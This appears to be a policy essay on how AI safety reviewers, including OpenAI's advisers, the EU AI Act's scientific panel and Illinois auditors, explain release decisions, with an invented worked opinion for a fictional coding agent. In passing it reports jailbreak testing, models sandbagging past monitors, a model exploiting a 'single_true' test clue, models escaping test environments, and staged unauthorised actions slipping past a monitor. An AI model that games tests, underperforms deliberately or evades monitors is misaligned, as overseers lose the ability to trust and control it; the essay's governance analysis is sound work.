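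Four private firms that OpenAI does not name in its account tried to break the safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to do what it should refuse. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This review is closer to an approval without reasons than the others are, because the account omits what the firms tried and what fell just below the criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that drew out help with attacks, and OpenAI says it then addressed them.

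None of these summaries contains a recommendation on whether to release Astra. AISI explicitly made no claim about whether monitors could catch the model overall, because it had not tested that. The outside testers reported findings and their limits, and somebody inside OpenAI had to draw an overall conclusion from them.

### Whose reasons the public has seen

OpenAI prepared an internal Safeguards Report before the release. OpenAI says that the report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient, and that the system card contains a public summary of it. The public can therefore read much of the evidence the group saw, but not the group's assessment of it.

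The same report could support several recommendations. The group might have approved the release without reservation, or only on the condition that OpenAI limit access to the most advanced cyber features. A minority might have wanted to wait until monitoring improved. OpenAI did limit access at first, but outsiders can't tell whether the advisers made this a condition or the executives decided it themselves, or whether the advisers had asked for more. If the leadership rejected part of the advice, its reasons are not public either.

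Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* mentions the advisory group or the board's committee. The committee may have reviewed Astra thoroughly. But because it can stop a release, its silence is like an ethics board's unexplained approval, and outsiders can infer at most that it did not object.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that the safeguards were good enough for release and, in the same post, that it was testing them with a new wave of attacks. It would help to know which results the reviewers had and which were still to come. The timing doesn't prove that the company decided too early, since such testing never really ends.

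Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its account of the alignment tests. It explained which tests it had built after training and expanded its warning that seeing no failures does not mean a model is reliable. The dated list of changes is good practice, and the revised account is more cautious than the first. But like the Kearl addendum, it can't show what the people who made the decision were thinking at the time. A dated copy of the advisory group's recommendation could show that, even if OpenAI published it later.

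### What has to stay secret

OpenAI itself gives the clearest reason for confidentiality. The internal report includes information that could help attackers, and the company withholds the names of the products Astra broke into because some remain unpatched. This is a strong argument for delaying publication, but most of the danger passes once the makers have repaired the flaws and users have had time to install the repairs. A patch could therefore trigger publication, as the end of a trial does.

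Some details may never be safe to publish. OpenAI wrote scenarios to plan its biological safeguards, each pairing a kind of attacker with a pathogen. It keeps them private because they could serve as instructions, but it showed them to selected outsiders for comment. Those reviewers could say publicly whether the scenarios were realistic and whether an important kind of attacker was missing, without revealing the contents.

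Publishing a test can also make it useless, because later models may learn the answers in training. OpenAI's doubts about Astra's perfect ExploitBench score show that this worry is real. Here too, the need for secrecy can end once the developer no longer needs the test. When OpenAI retired one of its biology tests, it disclosed that some early versions of its models had found a clue to the number of right answers in a setting's name, which contained "single_true".

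Commercial secrecy is the remaining ground for withholding reasons. Some of the biology tests use unpublished data from other companies and academics, who may want to keep it private. An AI developer could remove such information and publish the rest, as happens under EU medicines law.

None of this is a reason to keep the advisers' conclusions secret as well. OpenAI has already said publicly that its monitors can miss a model that underperforms on purpose, and an attacker would learn little more if the advisory group explained in a sentence why it accepted that risk.

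A better objection is that the group's members, who are employees, may be less candid about their doubts over a release if colleagues, journalists and opposing lawyers will read what they write. Publishing the arguments without names, as the Federal Reserve's minutes mostly do, would reduce this risk, but colleagues might still guess who wrote what in a small group of known executives.

### Meta's Oversight Board

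Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an outside body, the Oversight Board, that works under stronger rules. The board began hearing cases in 2020 and reviews how the company treats users' posts, not whether it should release an AI model. It publishes full decisions with reasons, including any minority views. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. Its policy recommendations are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly. The board therefore has both the power to decide, like OpenAI's board committee, and an advisory role, like the Safety Advisory Group, and it gives reasons for its conclusions in both.

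The Oversight Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. That May the board upheld the suspension but objected to making it indefinite, because Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite penalties. It gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty. In June Facebook set the suspension at two years and published criteria for similar cases. It could respond so specifically because the board had explained which parts of the decision it accepted and rejected.

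A safety committee reviewing an AI release would have to write faster than the board did and leave more out. Trump's posts were already public, so the board could discuss them without endangering anyone. The board also took almost four months from the suspension, whereas OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. But the committee could give its reasons in a few pages, since the company's technical report already contains most of the evidence.

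In the Trump decision, the board also reported that Facebook had declined to answer seven of its 46 questions and had answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about how Facebook's design had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. A safety committee could report refusals in the same way without revealing the information it had asked for.

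## What AI laws require reviewers to explain, and a worked release opinion

Meta's Oversight Board gives reasons because Meta set it up that way. Lawmakers in the European Union and Illinois now require some outside reviewers of AI to give reasons for their conclusions, but mainly when they find something wrong.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The European Commission enforces those rules through its AI Office. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and can send it a "qualified alert", the Act's term for a formal warning about a model.

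*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets the panel's rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Every EU country should have at least one member if it has a suitable applicant, and no country in the European Economic Area may have more than three.

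*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) criticised the national quotas before the Commission chose anyone. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, wanted people with direct experience of testing advanced models, and doubted that every small country could supply an expert. The Commission appointed all 60 members in June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists ten from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The independence rule may also exclude some good candidates, because people who test advanced models often work under contract to the developer.

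An alert goes through four steps, set out in the regulation and in the Act itself, which the European Commission's *Article 90* reproduces:

1. The panel must have "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
2. A majority of all the members must vote for the alert. With 60 members that means 31 votes, even if only 40 people take part.
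3. The alert must be "duly reasoned". It must name a contact at the company and describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can demand information from the company, evaluate the model or request changes. Otherwise it closes the alert.

The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, so its explanation can be modest. It might write that three companies in two countries found the same unusual intrusion in their systems, that the method matches one the model used in published tests, and that the panel doesn't know whether the developer has fixed the problem. This would give the AI Office something to investigate, and the panel wouldn't have to claim that the model was responsible.

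The AI Office can also ask for more information before it decides, as the Midland licensing board could have done. The two-week period starts only when the alert is complete.

### What the panel's rules leave out

The panel must explain an alert but not a decision against issuing one. If 30 members vote for an alert and 30 against, the regulation does not require anyone to record either side's reasons. It also doesn't require a minority opinion when the panel issues an alert, although EU law has long required one from the medicines committee. The panel could add both requirements to its rules of procedure.

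Those rules must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a text normally passes unless enough members object by a deadline. The regulation doesn't limit this method to routine business. If the panel used it for alerts, some of the 31 supporters might not have read the reasons they endorsed.

The AI Office must state its reasons if it refuses to get a document from a company for the panel, but the regulation does not say that it must explain why it closes an alert about a risk to the whole EU. The *Pfizer* judgment might require an explanation, since it obliges an EU institution to give specific reasons for departing from a scientific opinion. But the Council in *Pfizer* had departed from the advice to ban a product, and a court might not apply the same rule to a decision to take no action.

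The public may not see an alert either. The regulation requires publication of the panel's "opinions or recommendations", unless this would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. It does not specify whether an alert counts as one.

The panel had probably not issued an alert by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions none. It describes less formal work, in which the panel contributed questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of their test environments.

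Those questions show how hard it can be to get the facts an alert needs. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but at least a third of the members must agree, and the request must show that the panel's work cannot go ahead without the information.

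Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't, even a well-reasoned alert about such a model would achieve little.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than any other American state. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a developer of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if its revenue exceeded $500 million the year before, a threshold given in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

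The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. If the developer hasn't, the auditor must explain each deviation and recommend improvements (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Law firms disagree about how much the audit covers. Skadden says it covers the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026), which quotes from the Act, reads the audit as covering only the section on "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which developers set out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. On that reading, an auditor would not have to check whether a developer had reported its safety incidents.

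Under either reading, the audit checks compliance, which can be quite different from safety. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If the developer tests only four of its five new models, the auditor has to explain the missing test. If it gives all five a test so easy to pass that the results reveal nothing, it may have kept its promise, and the auditor has no deviation to explain.

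Like an ethics board, the auditor therefore has to explain only an unfavourable result. If a clean report were mistaken, the public would have no reasoning to check. Illinois could fix this by requiring auditors to give their reasons for finding compliance with the few promises that matter most.

A developer can extend the duty voluntarily. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill requires developers to implement the frameworks they publish, which must cover internal governance and outside evaluations. If a developer promised in its framework that its safety board would give written reasons before each release, an auditor would probably have to report any release without them. A one-line approval would be enough if the developer promised only that the board would "review" each release.

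The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. Cooley (2026) describes the summary as "high-level". Having the auditor write this summary would be better, since OpenAI's short safety page on Astra left out the strongest outside evidence against one of its claims. The auditor could also prepare the public version of the report and let the developer propose redactions, to remove trade secrets while keeping the explanation of any deviation.

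An annual audit will often come too late to affect a release. An auditor who arrived six months after Astra's launch could still find a broken promise, but customers would already have been using the model.

### Who has to explain

Most of the other AI rules put the duty to explain on the developer. Morrison Foerster notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an annual independent audit.

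| Rules | What the developer must explain | What an outside reviewer must explain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Its answers to the Commission's questions, and serious incidents | The facts and reasons behind a qualified alert |
| Illinois SB 315 | Its safety framework, its assessments of catastrophic risk, and safety incidents | Each deviation from the law, with recommendations |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same as in Illinois | Nothing in an annual audit, because neither law requires one |

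A developer can describe a review accurately and still leave out the reviewer's main doubt. Virkkunen said that the AI Act obliges companies to have outside experts test very capable models. A tester can provide the required test without giving an opinion on whether the model is safe enough.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also focuses on the developer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the part of the code on who manages risk inside a company. A developer must allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, and describe the allocation in its safety framework. It must also ensure that the people responsible take a "reasoned and balanced approach to risk". This requirement concerns how they think, and they could meet it without writing anything for outsiders.

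*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter to EU leaders, which complained that the most demanding duties on developers rest on the companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims such as test results. Their complaint is fair, but people who verify a company's claims also need to show how they did it, because otherwise the public has to take their conclusions on trust too.

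### A worked release opinion

The following example is an illustration, and the company, model, board and figures are all invented. Larkfield wants to release Heron, an AI agent that writes and runs code on customers' computers. Five outside experts sit on its safety board, which advises Larkfield's directors but can't stop a release. The board could write only:

> The Board has reviewed the safety evidence for Heron and has no objection to its release on 3 March.

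Or it could write:

> *Question.* Larkfield has asked whether it should release Heron to all its customers on 3 March. Its policy allows this if we expect no more than five serious unauthorised actions a week to get past its safeguards. One example is deleting files a customer told Heron to leave alone. We did not consider other risks.
>
> *Evidence.* We read Larkfield's test results and an outside tester's report. We also questioned the engineers who built the monitor, a program that stops Heron when it breaks its instructions. Nobody has tested Heron on tasks longer than eight hours. Larkfield declined to show us records of how Heron behaved when its own staff used it.
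>
> *Findings.* Heron took no serious unauthorised action in 60,000 simulated tasks, so the true rate in such tasks is unlikely to be above one in 20,000. The monitor stopped 180 of the 200 unauthorised actions that Larkfield staged to test it. The outside tester reported that Heron connected to the internet in three of 40 tasks. We do not count these as unauthorised, because the tester had told Heron to use any source it could reach.
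>
> *Reasoning.* Larkfield expects customers to run a million tasks a week. At a rate of one in 20,000, Heron would take 50 serious unauthorised actions a week, and the monitor would miss about five. This only just meets the policy, and real tasks may differ from simulated ones. At 400,000 tasks a week, the monitor would miss about two. We recommend the lower number as a precaution. We have not found that Heron behaves worse in real use.
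>
> *Conclusion and conditions.* By four votes to one, we advise Larkfield to release Heron if it limits use to 400,000 tasks a week until we have reviewed the first month's records, stops every task after eight hours, and suspends Heron if it confirms more than two serious unauthorised actions in a week. Two of the four would have supported the release without the limit on weekly tasks.
>
> *Minority opinion.* One member would wait. The engineers who built the monitor also staged the actions used to test it, so the monitor may do worse against actions they did not think of. If it stops only half, about ten a week could get through even at 400,000 tasks. An outside team could repeat the test in two weeks.
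>
> *Confidential annex.* The annex describes how 20 staged actions got past the monitor. We have given it to Larkfield's directors and will publish it when Larkfield has fixed these weaknesses. All the reasons for our conclusion appear above, at least in outline.

The figure of one in 20,000 comes from a standard calculation. If that were the true rate, 60,000 tasks would include three serious unauthorised actions on average, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. The board can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower, as long as the simulated tasks resemble real ones.

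The long version is much more useful to Larkfield's directors. They can see that the weekly limit decides the vote, because only two of the five members would support a release without it. They can also see that two weeks and an outside team would settle the dissenting member's main worry, and decide whether the delay is worth it.

They can also find faults in the opinion. The majority never answers the dissenting member, although her point undermines the 90% figure its calculation depends on. The plan to suspend Heron also relies on Larkfield finding out about actions its monitor missed. A director who noticed this might ask how the company would learn of them, and perhaps require customers to report deleted files. The short version would have the same faults if the board reasoned the same way, but nobody outside the board could find them.

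Each part of the opinion addresses a problem from an earlier case.

| Part of the opinion | The case behind it |
|---|---|
| The question and the policy's limit | OpenAI didn't state the level of risk at which it would have judged Astra's safeguards inadequate. |
| The records Larkfield withheld | Meta's Oversight Board reported which questions Facebook had declined to answer. |
| Why the three internet connections don't count | NICE lost in court because it didn't explain why it rejected Servier's evidence on hip fractures. |
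| The step from a rate to a weekly total | The Kearl panel relied on a limit per barrel without explaining how it would control the mine's total emissions. |
| Precaution stated separately from findings | The ozone panel mixed the two, which left the EPA with less to answer. |
| Conditions | Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's advisers asked for the limits on Astra's cyber features. |
| Differences within the majority | The tally of an FDA committee can hide members' different reasons. |
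| The minority opinion | The EU medicines committee must record dissenting members' grounds. |
| An annex with a date or event for its release | The FDA can ask for a trial committee's closed minutes once the trial is over. |

### How long an explanation takes

Heron's reasoned opinion is only a few hundred words long. If one member spent a day drafting it and the other four spent two hours each on corrections, the work would take about 16 hours. Most of the possible delay comes from the dissenting member's proposal to repeat a test, which would take two weeks. The members could have asked for that test without giving reasons, so those two weeks should not be counted as time spent on the explanation.

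The time spent writing still matters when a review is very short. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, and a day spent on a report would have used up a third of them. A developer can avoid this by giving testers access for an agreed number of days and setting the report deadline after access ends but before the release.

Boards can also save time by relying on the developer's own "safety case", the engineering term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If Larkfield had already written one, the board could state which steps it accepted and explain only where it disagreed or needed a condition. The board could do this only if readers of its opinion could also read the safety case. Under *Dover*, planning committees can rely on their officers' reports in much the same way.

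Explaining a release decision is harder when the release is urgent. Suppose Larkfield discovers that criminals are using a flaw in the current version of Heron and wants to replace that version the same night. The board could approve the new version in a paragraph that gives its main reason and lists what it hasn't checked, then write a full opinion within a week. The board should keep the first paragraph unchanged, since the Kearl addendum showed how hard it is to tell whether later reasons are the original ones.

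### Reasons that would fit any model

A board that has to give reasons may learn to write ones that explain nothing. For example, "The Board considered all the relevant evidence and is satisfied that the safeguards are appropriate" could be written about a chess program as easily as about Heron, so it doesn't explain why Heron's safeguards are appropriate.

A reader can test a paragraph for boilerplate by replacing the model's name with another model's. If the paragraph still makes sense, it probably gives no reason specific to the case. The opinion on Heron soon stops making sense under another name, because the 60,000 tasks, the missed actions and the eight-hour limit are all specific to Heron.

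Standard wording is sometimes useful. A trial committee deliberately repeats the same sentence so that its advice doesn't reveal the results. Financial auditors also use nearly identical wording when they approve a company's accounts, which makes any departure from it easy to notice. But readers learn little from this wording about how hard the approval was. American rules now also require auditors of large public companies to describe the matters that needed their most difficult judgements.

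AI auditors in Illinois could follow that model. SB 315 requires them to use generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which could include a short account of the two or three hardest judgements in each audit, even when the developer has complied. For example, if a developer promised "regular" testing in its framework and tested twice in a year, the auditor might state those facts and explain why they considered that enough.

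Such a rule won't stop a board from agreeing on a release in a phone call and asking a lawyer to write specific, convincing reasons afterwards. Australia's High Court required medical panels to give their actual path of reasoning, but an outsider can rarely prove that a panel gave a different one. Dated drafts, and notes of each member's view made before the discussion, would make it harder to invent the reasoning later.

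### Whether reviewers could be sued for their reasons

Reviewers may also avoid giving reasons because lawyers could use them in court. Suppose the monitor misses an unauthorised action and Heron deletes a hospital's records. The hospital's lawyers would quote the minority opinion to show that the board knew the monitor might be weaker than its test suggested. If the board had written only that it had no objection, the lawyers would have less to quote.

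But a bare approval also carries legal risk because it states no limits. If Heron deleted the records ten hours into a task, the board could point to its advice to stop every task after eight. A board that had written only one line of approval would need other evidence that it never approved longer tasks. Giving reasons therefore creates more legal risk for careless reviewers than for careful ones, though even a careful reviewer might have to pay a lawyer to show that they were careful.

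The Illinois law itself seems to add little to this risk. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, says it allows civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and private citizens can't sue under it. Someone harmed by a model might still sue an auditor for negligence under the general law, and a developer might sue for breach of contract. For a developer at the $500 million threshold, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas an ordinary lawsuit could be a much more serious threat to a small auditing firm.

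Protecting developers from lawsuits whenever a reviewer has approved a model would be a mistake, even though it would reassure reviewers. In *Bennett v. Spear*, a wildlife agency's advice was powerful because following it brought immunity. If an AI auditor's approval brought the same benefit, developers would have a strong reason to hire whichever auditor approved models most easily, and the auditor would have a reason to say as little as possible about its doubts.

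A narrower protection could cover only the reviewer, and only for an honest opinion that states the evidence, the gaps and the reasoning. Heron's board would then be safer printing the minority opinion than hiding it. The protection should not extend to a reviewer who knew about a failed test and left it out, because a reader cannot tell from the opinion that anything is missing.
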